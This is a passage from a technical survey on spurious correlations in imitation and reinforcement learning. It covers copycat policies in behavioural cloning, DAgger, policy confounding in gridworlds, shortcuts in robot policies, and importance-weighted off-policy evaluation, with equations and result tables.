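| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

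The collision counts vary a lot between runs, but the distance falls by almost half. An engineer choosing between the two policies by held-out perplexity would pick the one that drives worse.

### One mistake in a hundred steps

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem when the misleading cue is the previous action. Their example is a car at a traffic light. Suppose that in a 100-step recording, the expert brakes until the light turns green at step 11, then drives. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action differs from the expert only at step 11. But when the policy controls the car, it repeats its own previous action, so once it is braking at the light, it never starts driving.

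| Correct action and previous action | Steps in the recording | Steps in the copycat's own run |
|---|---|---|
| Brake after braking | 10 | 10 |
| Drive after braking | 1 | 90 |
| Drive after driving | 89 | 0 |

The copycat is right 99% of the time on the recording and 10% on the road. These rows are groups in the sense used for classifiers, and the copycat's worst-group error is already 100% before it drives. Group DRO would catch this failure if someone recorded the previous action as the cue. But its bound would hold on the road only if the images in each group stayed the same. The one recorded frame of "drive after braking" shows a light that has just changed, while images from a car that has waited at a green light for a minute may show other cars steering around it.

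Real clones show a milder version of this behaviour. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, using runs of six simulated robots. For every robot, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, the squared prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Some clones trained to make a robot run never started to move. The clones did not receive past actions directly, but they could infer them from two successive observations.

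*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports similar evidence from an intervention test in a driving simulator. A clone with access to history repeated its previous action in nearly half of the cases, regardless of the scene. The paper's fix reduced this to 16.18%.

Training on average loss can favor a policy that copies past actions over one that drives well. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares two errors on the expert's data: the share of frames where the action changes unpredictably, which copying gets wrong, and the error of the policy that would drive best. If actions change unpredictably in 1% of frames, but the best driver disagrees with the expert in 3% because the images are hard to interpret, copying has the lower loss. The paper presents this as an intuition rather than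 a full theory, since some other policy might both drive well and fit the data better.

### Searching for the causes of an action

To remove such cues, de Haan and colleagues look for the inputs that actually influence the expert. Each of n inputs may or may not be a cause, so there are $2^n$ candidate causal graphs, or 16,384 for their 14-input version of Hopper. They train one network for all of them by hiding random subsets of the inputs:

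$$\pi_G(X)=f_\phi\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

Here G is a list of ones and zeros, and $X\odot G$ keeps only the inputs marked with a one. The network also receives G, which shows which inputs are missing.

The researchers cannot identify the right G from held-out recordings, because the version with the brake light fits them at least as well. They therefore run the policy with different masks and record the return of each run. A linear model fitted to these returns gives every input a score, so a single episode provides evidence about all the inputs. The next mask is more likely to include inputs with high scores. In another variant of the method, an expert labels the states where the masks lead to the most disagreement.

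In MountainCar and Hopper, searching by running the policy found the true causes within tens of episodes. The Atari images first had to be compressed into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the search then matched a policy trained on compressed images without the symbol, but expert labels did not help in the Atari games.

The method relies on each input number describing one thing. Mixing MountainCar's inputs by rotating them lowered the final reward from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert labels.

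*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither rewards nor further queries to the expert. Each demonstration starts in a randomly chosen state. Later in an episode, almost everything is correlated through a shared past, but a randomly set first state has no past to create such correlations. The algorithm keeps an input only if some part of the first state is statistically related both to that input and to the expert's next few actions.

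With unlimited demonstrations and some assumptions about the system, the algorithm provably never hides an input that the expert uses. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and Reacher, a two-jointed arm, it did much better than plain cloning. It performed almost as well as a policy whose designers had hidden the misleading signal by hand, although a gap remained on Reacher.

### Confounding or covariate shift?

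De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder, since they influence both what the expert sees now and what the expert does now. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, disagree. The recordings contain the previous state and action, so nothing is hidden, and the expert's response to a state is the same whether the state arose naturally or someone set it by hand:

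$$P(a_t\mid \mathrm{do}(s_t))=P(a_t\mid s_t)$$

With unlimited data on all states and a model able to represent the expert, cloning would then recover the expert's policy, whether or not the input includes the brake light. On this view, the failures come from too little data or too limited a model. Training leaves some error, and a feature such as the previous action concentrates that error in situations where one mistake leads to more. Spencer and colleagues call the result covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the right action for each input stays the same.

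The two accounts differ on whether better training is enough. Spencer and colleagues report reasonable results from repeating earlier experiments with stronger optimisation and other model classes. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. The experiments by de Haan and colleagues partly support this, since in some tasks the policies with the extra input caught up after more demonstrations. But data on all states is hard to get. For example, a competent driver doesn't stay stopped at a green light, so the demonstrations don't show what to do there.

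Real confounding occurs when the recordings omit something that affects the actions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) use the example of airline fares in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. The expert sets a profit margin, and changing operating costs then shift the fare, but the data contain only the fares. If costs stay high for several days, a high fare yesterday predicts a high fare today, and a clone learns this pattern as if it were part of the expert's policy. More data make the estimate more precise but do not remove this error.

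Shao and colleagues assume that this noise simply adds to the action and that its effects disappear after k steps. History from at least k steps ago, written $h_{t-k}$, is then unrelated to today's noise but still informative about today's situation. They look for a policy $\pi_h$ whose errors are zero on average given that older history:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0$$

The longer the noise lasts, the less the older history reveals about the present, and the harder it becomes to find the policy.

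### Three regimes and three bounds

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems by whether the model can represent the expert and whether the expert visits the states the model reaches. In the "easy" regime, the model can represent the expert, so enough data bring the error to zero. In the "hard" regime, the model cannot represent the expert and reaches states the expert never visited. In the "Goldilocks" regime between them, the model is still imperfect, but the expert visits every state it reaches, so the ratio of the model's state density to the expert's stays below some constant C.

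Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run of T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues compare the expert with the clone by handing over one more step at a time:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi}}\big[Q^*_t(s,\pi(s))-Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s))\big]\le uT\varepsilon$$

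$Q^*_t(s,a)$ is the cost from step t on of taking action a in state s and then following the expert, and $d_t^{\pi}$ is the clone's state distribution at step t. Each term is at most u times the probability that the clone and expert disagree, so ε here is the error rate on the clone's own states. Measuring ε on the expert's states instead adds a factor of C to the bound. Without a bound on C, only the quadratic bound T²ε remains. The table uses ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5.

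| Bound on the extra cost | States that define ε | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T²ε | The expert's | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| TCuε | The expert's | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Tuε | The clone's | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

A run of 100 steps can contain at most 100 mistakes, so the quadratic bound already allows a mistake at every step. The copycat at the traffic light errs on 1% of the expert's steps but on 90 of its own 100. If the state consists only of the light's colour and the previous action, the copycat spends 90% of its time at a green light having just braked, compared with 1% for the expert. That makes C = 90, and the bound TCuε is also 90, which equals the copycat's number of mistakes.

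The values 100 and 1 in the middle column refer to error rates on different states, so they don't compare two methods with the same test result. Ross and colleagues prove the quadratic theorem with ε measured on the expert's states, but Spencer and colleagues blur the distinction by restating it with ε measured on the clone's. The restated version is true because u cannot exceed T, but it doesn't describe what low error on recordings guarantees. The linear bound also depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. If a single wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u is close to T, and the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one.

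For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose weighting each recorded example by its density ratio, as one would for a classifier with a known test distribution. The weights and the policy depend on each other, so their algorithm alternates between running the policy in a simulator and retraining it. The extra cost is then at most Tu(ε + γ), where ε is the weighted error and γ is the error in the estimated ratios. They had little room to show a gain on the benchmarks, because plain cloning was already close to the expert on most of them.

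### DAgger

Ross and colleagues reduce the clone's error on the states it visits by asking the expert what to do in those states. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
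5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The copycat's first run at the traffic light adds ten frames labelled "brake" and 90 labelled "drive". In the combined 200 frames, repeating the previous action is wrong 91 times, while following the light is always right. The new frames stop the misleading cue from predicting the label, without anyone having to identify the cue.

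During data collection, the expert can also take some of the actions, so that a poor early policy doesn't fill the data with useless states. If the loss is strongly convex, then after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states collected in all N rounds. DAgger cannot make up for a model that is too weak to fit those states.

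In a kart-racing game, plain cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles, since the expert always jumped from further away and had never demonstrated how to get free. DAgger added those situations to the training data, and the agent learned to escape from them.

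This approach requires an expert who can answer questions about hundreds or thousands of unfamiliar states. In experiments by de Haan and colleagues, it needed hundreds of answers for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper to match the rewards of their own method. A human driver also cannot safely demonstrate what to do just before a crash.

### Debiasing a clone without new data

Wen and colleagues compared several fixes in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, on its test with the most traffic. The policies received the current camera image and, except in the first row, six earlier ones. In one version they also received the car's speed. The table gives the share of test drives each policy completed.

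| Method | With speed | Without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| History, average loss | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| History, with random parts hidden in training | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| History, adversarial removal of the past action | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| History, more weight on rare kinds of action | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| History, boosting | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| History, more weight on keyframes | 43.4% | 36.8% |
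| DAgger, 120,000 expert answers | 35.2% | 28.3% |

Dropping the history works well when the speed reading supplies what a single image lacks, and badly otherwise. The adversarial method, from the group's 2020 paper, removes information more selectively. It trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to make that prediction fail. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training does not push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. In CARLA, this method improved on plain cloning by less than three points.

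The keyframe method is a form of reweighting. A small network predicts each expert action from earlier actions alone, and frames where it fails, such as the one where the light changes, get more weight in training the real policy. Just Train Twice also uses a first network's mistakes, but here the first network's only input is the suspected cue. Boosting, which weights frames by the full policy's mistakes, did worst, likely because those mistakes include frames that are hard for unrelated reasons. Very large weights could also produce a car that failed to keep its lane.

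These figures come from drives in the simulator, so they include any shift the policy causes. CARLA's expert is a program that can compute the right action in any state, so the researchers could measure the clone's error on its own drives. Keyframe weighting lowered this error from 0.11 to 0.07 when speed was an input and from 0.40 to 0.16 when it wasn't. On stored frames, with speed as an input, keyframe weighting had a slightly higher overall error than plain cloning. Despite its lower error on its own drives, it only matched the single-image policy when speed was available.

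The evidence for invariance penalties is weaker. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) applies the IRM penalty to adversarial imitation. In this method, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. The environments are different experts or earlier versions of the agent. With one training algorithm, the penalty raised the score of a simulated four-legged robot from 2,163 to 4,291, about the expert's level, although scores varied widely between runs.

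In a simple navigation task, Ovinnikov and Buhmann's table shows that the penalty improved the score in 16 of 32 cases, across two methods, four penalty strengths and four training schedules. This does not support their description of the effect as consistently positive. The agent also practises in the environment throughout training, so these results provide little evidence about repairing a clone from recordings alone.

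### Camera positions and backgrounds in robot policies

Newer robot policies learn from large collections of demonstrations and take instructions in ordinary language. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million episodes from many separate data sets. When three policies trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel, they picked up a can instead. The two tasks came from different parts of the pool.

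Each part of the pool has its own scenes, camera positions and tasks, so the look of a scene can reveal the task without the instruction. Xing and colleagues model this with two equally large data sets that share no tasks and no viewpoints. If task and viewpoint are independent within each data set, their normalised mutual information, which is 1 when each determines the other, is

$$\bar I=\frac{4}{C_{\text{div}}+4}$$

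where $C_{\text{div}}$ adds up the entropy of tasks and viewpoints in both data sets. With one task and one viewpoint per data set, it is 1. With four equally common tasks and viewpoints in each, $C_{\text{div}}$ is 8 bits and the value falls to one third. Variety helps only if it preserves the independence. When the researchers went from two viewpoints to ten but gave each task its own, one policy's success on new combinations dropped to zero.

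They then trained π0, a pretrained robot policy, on a real arm with one object filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. It succeeded 20% of the time when the viewpoints were swapped. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised this to 75%, while generating artificial images from the other viewpoint instead raised it to 55%.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a similar success with a robot that pulls books from a shelf. In the demonstrations, a white background usually appeared with horizontal pulling, so the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was stacked on top, and that book fell. The paper reports that identifying the demonstrations responsible and rebalancing the data raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

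These repairs work much as they do for classifiers because the arm's movements don't affect the background or a fixed camera. The experimenter changes only which cues are paired with which tasks. A previous action, by contrast, comes from the policy at every step.

A camera on the robot's wrist is closer to the second case because it moves with the arm. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes one method that removes the wrist image only while the gripper is closed, and notes that discarding an input permanently may remove information that other tasks need. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) leaves the trained policy unchanged. It compares the action probabilities for an image with those for the same image with the relevant object masked, and shifts the choice towards actions that depend on the object. This improved three policies across 15 tasks in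 simulation and on real robots, but it requires detecting objects in every frame.

People can also point out the relevant objects during the demonstration. If a cup always stands beside a bowl, a robot may learn to reach for the spot next to the bowl. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher attaches a marker to the cup and says what to pick up, and the robot learns to ignore the rest. Dai and colleagues report that this approach succeeds more often than methods that infer the relevant features on their own, especially in new situations.

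### Text that a model has written itself

Language models also start with behavioral cloning. They learn to predict the next word of existing text from the correct earlier words, but when they write, the earlier words are their own. Ross and colleagues tested a small version of this problem with a program that read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as an input. Reading each letter separately gave 82% accuracy, training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6%, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The differences are small because the previous guess is a minor part of the input and cannot change the image of the next letter.

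Earlier answers matter more in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, where past mistakes raised the error rate of some models but not others. The effect on long tasks depends on the size of that increase. With a constant error rate of 1% per step, a model averages one mistake in 100 steps and three in 300. If each mistake adds one percentage point to the rate, it averages about 1.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 19 in 300.

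For models that do compound their errors, on-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea by having a stronger model correct text that the weaker one wrote.

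## Correlations created by the agent's own policy

The brake light was already a misleading cue in the expert's recordings. An agent that learns by trial and error starts without recordings, and its first, nearly random actions may produce data with no misleading cue. One can appear later, once the agent has settled on one way of doing the task. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2024), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding.

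### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far right. Only at the starting cell does the agent see a green or purple signal, which shows which goal to reach. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for every step. It always sees its location and can remember earlier observations.

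Suppose 500 episodes begin with a green signal and 500 with a purple one. While the agent moves at random, it takes the upper path about as often after purple as after green, so it has to remember the signal to know where to go. With practice it finds a short route to each goal, taking the upper path after green and the lower path after purple.

From then on, every visit to the upper path comes from a green episode. The rule "on the upper path, head for the green goal" always gives the right action, and so does the rule that uses the remembered signal. The agent's data no longer contain cases where the two rules differ, so training doesn't penalize the network for dropping the signal. This happens only if the two routes don't overlap. The maze has other equally short routes, and an agent that kept switching between them would still need to remember the signal.

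For the test, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that relies on location then heads for the wrong goal. Suau and colleagues call the missing ability out-of-trajectory generalization, which means coping with routes the agent doesn't normally take through the same environment.

Suau and colleagues checked whether the networks ignored the signal by switching its colour in the agent's remembered observations and measuring how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the upper right cell, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps, that effect had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start.

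### Observing a location and being put there

A state representation Φ keeps some of the variables that describe a state and drops the rest. In the maze, for example, it might keep only the location. Write φ for the values it keeps at one step and φ′ for those it keeps at the next. A policy π confounds Φ if at least one of these inequalities holds for some φ, φ′ and action a:

$$R^{\pi}(\varphi,a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\varphi),a)$$

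$$P^{\pi}(\varphi'\mid\varphi,a)\neq P^{\pi}(\varphi'\mid\mathrm{do}(\varphi),a)$$

Here R is the reward and P is the probability of what comes next. The left sides cover only states that π visits. On the right, someone sets the kept variables by hand, and every state with those values counts, including those π never visits. An agent following the settled policy always earns 1 point at the green goal, but an agent placed there by hand earns or loses 1 point, depending on the signal.

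In Ding and colleagues' driving example, the sun and human activity linked darkness to quiet streets. In the maze, the policy creates the link between signal and location, because it chooses each move in response to what came before.

The paper's main theorem concerns a smallest set of variables that predicts rewards and next states everywhere in the environment. In the maze, this set is the signal and the location. If part of the set is enough to predict rewards and next states in the states that π visits, then π confounds the representation that uses only that part. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, observing the variables and setting them would give the same answer in every state, so the smaller set would work everywhere and the original set would not be a smallest one.

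The theorem doesn't establish that a network will find the smaller set, so experiments have to test this. A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If an agent always makes the same moves from the same starting cell, a clock predicts its location perfectly, and the agent can choose its moves using only the clock.

### PPO and DQN in three gridworlds

The other two test environments are equally simple. In Key2Door, the agent fetches a key near one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. In training it always starts near the key, so it can learn that being near the door means having the key. In the test it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent crosses a two-row grid. Its best route stays in the top row, so it can ignore the row number until a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. Memory can't be the whole problem here, because the agent sees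 its row and column at every step and nothing is hidden.

Suau and colleagues compared two standard algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates a policy using only runs of the current version. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the return of each action and learns from a replay buffer, a store of experiences that can include those of earlier policies. The table shows how performance on the altered environments changed, averaged over ten training runs.

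| Training method | Frozen T-Maze | Diversion | Key2Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls |
| PPO, 20% random actions | Stays high | Better than without noise | No improvement |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 | Stays high | Stays high | Stays high |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 | Falls | Worse than with the large buffer | Worse than with the large buffer |
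| DQN, buffer of 10,000, final exploration rate 0.1 | Stays high | Better than without exploration | No improvement |

PPO's test performance began to fall when the agent committed to one route, but its training performance stayed good, so the training curve alone would not have revealed the drop.

Buffer size matters because the buffer discards its oldest experiences first. In the standard set-up, the exploration rate, which is the share of actions that DQN picks at random, fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 therefore contains nothing from that phase after step 30,000. A buffer of 100,000 still contains all of it at step 100,000, as a fifth of its contents, and loses the last of it at step 120,000. If training goes on long enough, a large buffer should therefore only postpone the problem. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*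 (2023) also found, in a gridworld with four rooms, that a more diverse buffer led to better performance in states the agent could have reached in training.

Permanent randomness keeps producing new counterexamples, but only if a few stray moves can reach one. In Diversion, a single move down takes the agent into the other row. Key2Door is harder. In a follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calculated how often an agent at location 6, next to the door, lacks the key. The agent starts at location 2 and can move only left or right. To reach location 6 without the key, it must make four more moves away from the key than towards it.

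If 20% of actions are random and half of those are right, an otherwise perfect agent still makes the best move 90% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one in 2,000 visits to location 6 occurs without the key. This probably explains why noise didn't help in Key2Door, although the 2024 version differed slightly and did not show the agent whether it had the key.

### Groups that empty as training succeeds

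An engineer training a classifier can count the images of cows on sand before training starts, but in Key2Door the corresponding count depends on how good the agent has become. The first two columns of the table come from Suau's calculation. The last column shows the density ratio that would give equal weight to visits with and without the key.

| Probability of the best move | Visits to location 6 without the key | Weight needed for each |
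|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 6.9% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 28 |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | About 170 |
| 0.9 | Below 0.05% | Above 1,000 |

(Even a random agent usually has the key at location 6, so this cue isn't entirely the policy's doing. In the Frozen T-Maze, random movement gives no such head start.)

Suppose an engineer sets the weights from the first row, 3 for visits without the key and 0.6 for visits with it, and doesn't update them. When the agent makes the best move 80% of the time, visits without the key make up only 1.5% of the weighted data instead of half. Updating the weights helps only while the data still includes visits without the key. If the policy never reaches location 6 without the key, that case is outside the support of its data, even though the environment still permits it.

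Group DRO has the same problem. Its bound still covers the missing case if the engineer has defined a group for it, but training can't measure the loss of a group with no current examples. A store of examples from earlier policies, such as DQN's large buffer, can fill that gap. Just Train Twice would have to find its error set before the policy settles, because a network that relies on location makes no mistakes on data from the settled policy.

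Invariance methods might do better, because the link between location and signal changes from one policy to the next while the reward for reaching a given goal after a given signal stays the same. Successive policies could therefore serve as training environments, as in Ovinnikov and Buhmann's experiments, but Suau and colleagues did not try this.

One form of reweighting does keep up with the policy, and many reinforcement learning algorithms already include it. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the average return from that situation. When the network's estimate of the average uses only the representation Φ, Suau shows that

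$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s,a)=\big(1-P^{\pi}(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\big)\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\tilde Q\big)$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return of the action and $\tilde Q$ is the average return of the other state–action pairs that look the same under Φ. The first factor is close to 0 for common pairs and close to 1 for rare ones.

For a network that sees only location 6, the return of moving right is 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the agent makes the best move 90% of the time, the corresponding advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. Weighting by advantage helps because the common examples, each weighted by only 0.006, barely strengthen the tendency to move right whenever the agent is at location 6. It can't supply missing examples. The exact average update is the same with returns or advantages, so advantages help only because training uses small samples.

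In the same three gridworlds, PPO trained on advantages did well in both the normal and the altered environments, while PPO trained on raw returns did poorly in the altered ones. Larger batches helped the version trained on raw returns in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

This seems to conflict with the 2024 results, because standard PPO already uses advantages. Suau's explanation is that most implementations normalize advantages within each batch, which removes the weighting. When Suau restored normalization in Key2Door, the agents failed again. That supports the explanation, but Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and does not guarantee that the learned representation will be causal.

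### Is the habit a mistake?

The agent loses nothing by ignoring the signal as long as it stays on its usual route. Suau and colleagues accept that such habits can be an advantage when memory, computing power or data are limited. In the Frozen T-Maze, the wrong goal gives 2 points less than the right one. If something pushes the agent onto the other path once in 1,000 episodes, the habit loses an average of 0.002 points per episode, which may be too little to justify remembering the signal. For a finished agent in a closed environment, the habit can be a sensible way to save resources.

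However, the policy changes while the agent is learning. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, describe how an agent's current policy can make its next update harmful. In their example, an agent usually arrives in one state and occasionally in another, and its network treats the two as identical because its current policy earns almost the same in both. Exploration then reveals a new action that earns 2 points in the common state. In the rare state, which has probability ε, the same action loses 2/ε points. If ε is 0.1, an agent that switches to the new action in both states can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2 points, which is worse than before.

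Nothing in training pushed the network to separate the two states until the policy changed. Delgrange and colleagues therefore limit how much each update may change the probability of any action. Their algorithm matched or exceeded standard algorithms on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, but those tests measured the usual game score, not how well the agent performs when it leaves its usual route.

Another objection is that ice, a diversion sign and a new starting cell all change the environment, so the failures could be ordinary failures under exogenous shift. Suau and colleagues reply that the changes only force the agent onto routes that were possible, and even probable, in the original environment. They compare this with an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. When the corridor it normally takes to the coffee machine is blocked, the robot goes through the printer room and comes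 back with a copy, because it had previously entered that room only to make copies. The researchers admit that the blocked corridor is itself a change.

The reply is convincing for Key2Door, where only the starting cell differs, and slightly less so for the ice, which also changes the effect of the agent's moves. In the swap test's terms, the push comes from the environment, but the agent's training made it harmful.

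In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) had one trained agent control a simulated robot and then hand over to another in the middle of a run, without changing the environment's rules. On a humanoid robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of normal tests but in 81.6% of handovers from other PPO agents. For soft actor-critic, the figures were 0.92% and 38.0%. On a four-legged robot, which is harder to knock over, PPO failed in only 3.5% of handovers. Starting some training episodes from states the agent had reached earlier cut soft actor-critic's failures by more than a factor of three in most settings.

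Suau and colleagues consider this a simple form of policy confounding. But the agents may have failed because they had never practised in those postures rather than because they had learned to ignore a variable. Telling the two explanations apart would require a test like the switched signal in the maze.

### Evidence beyond the three gridworlds

As of late 2026, no one appears to have directly replicated policy confounding outside gridworlds. The 2025 follow-up comes from the original paper's first author and uses the same three environments. Other recent work finds related failures in richer settings but does not show that policy confounding causes them.

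The closest study is by Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. They trained agents on a small cross-shaped grid with the goal at the centre. Each of four versions had its own background colour and starting arm, so the colour perfectly predicted the right move along the best routes. A PPO agent learned all four versions but failed on a new background colour. If an agent trains on every state it can reach, each colour appears with every arm and no longer predicts the right move. The designers chose the colours, but the correlation depends on the policy because it exists only on the routes a successful agent takes.

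Weltevrede and colleagues' remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with pure exploration and trains the agent only on what follows. This improved performance on new versions of a four-room gridworld, a first-person maze with camera images and simulated control tasks. They also found that more exploration is not always better. One alternative explored more of the four-room environment than Explore-Go but generalized worse and estimated returns less accurately. Wrong estimates can introduce new spurious correlations, because the network has to fit them using whatever features happen to match.

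Racing drones show a similar dependence on a familiar route. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on one track each. When they added a gate directly on one agent's usual path, the agent cleared the gate and then crashed. Another agent turned the wrong way on a new track, in the direction its training track had required. The single-track agents completed none of the unseen tracks, compared with 69.8% for an agent trained on many. These tests changed what the drones observed, so they don't isolate out-of-trajectory failure.

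Language-model agents can also learn misleading cues during reinforcement learning. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted superficial cues in prompts, and agents learned to choose tools by the cue instead of by need. The shortcuts largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. An experimenter can keep a planted cue below that level, but a cue that the policy creates may strengthen as the agent improves, as it does in Key2Door.

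## Off-policy reinforcement learning: what old data can say about a new policy

DQN's large replay buffer helped because it kept experiences from earlier policies. An engineer might also want to use old data to estimate how a repaired robot will perform before it takes a step. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy gathered. Offline reinforcement learning uses such data to choose a new policy without any new trials. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025) argue in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* that most practical reinforcement learning problems are offline, because experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or expensive.

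### One weight per step

Let μ be the policy that gathered the data and π the new policy. For a single decision, the engineer can weight each recorded reward by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,r(s,a)\right]=\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,r(s,a)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right]$$

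Importance weighting gives an average that is correct in expectation because the old probabilities cancel, as long as μ has some chance of taking every action that π might take. If the old robot stayed and crossed equally often at the study door and the new one always crosses, recorded crossings get a weight of 2 and recorded stays get 0.

For an episode of H steps, the weight is the probability of the whole sequence under π divided by its probability under μ. With the same environment in both cases, only the policies' factors remain:

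$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose μ chooses between two actions with equal probability and π is deterministic. Each recorded action that matches π's doubles the weight, and a single mismatch makes it zero.

| Steps | Weight of an episode that agrees throughout | Share of recorded episodes that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
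| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

With 1,000 recorded episodes of 20 steps, there is a 99.9% chance that none agrees with π, in which case the estimate is zero. If one does agree, the estimate is more than 1,000 times that episode's return. The estimate is correct on average, but neither outcome helps the engineer.

Rebalancing the cow and camel photographs takes only one factor per picture, and that factor is at most 10. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the standard bound for testing a classifier, by which 1,000 test examples measure any fixed classifier's error rate to within 4.3 points with 95% confidence. Weights of up to 10 increase the number of examples needed by roughly a factor of 10 at most. For a policy, the corresponding factor is exponential in the horizon. If π never makes an action more than $C_A$ times as likely as μ does, then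 with n episodes and a largest possible return of $V_{\max}$, the bound is

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim V_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{(C_A)^H}{n}\log\frac1\delta}$$

where δ is the probability that the bound fails and ≲ leaves out a constant. Importance weighting can therefore still work for a very small repair. If no action becomes more than 5% likelier, no weight exceeds 2.7 after 20 steps, although after 200 steps the limit is about 17,000.

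### Weighting states instead of episodes

Jiang and Xie show that importance weighting is itself part of the problem, using an environment with one state and two actions that both lead back to that state. A thousand random episodes of 20 steps contain about 10,000 uses of each action, enough to estimate each action's reward and therefore the return of any policy. Importance weighting discards almost all of this data because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case.

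Marginalized importance weighting uses a density ratio for each state instead:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{s\sim d_t^{\mu}}\left[w_t(s)\,r_t^{\pi}(s)\right],\qquad w_t(s)=\frac{d_t^{\pi}(s)}{d_t^{\mu}(s)}$$

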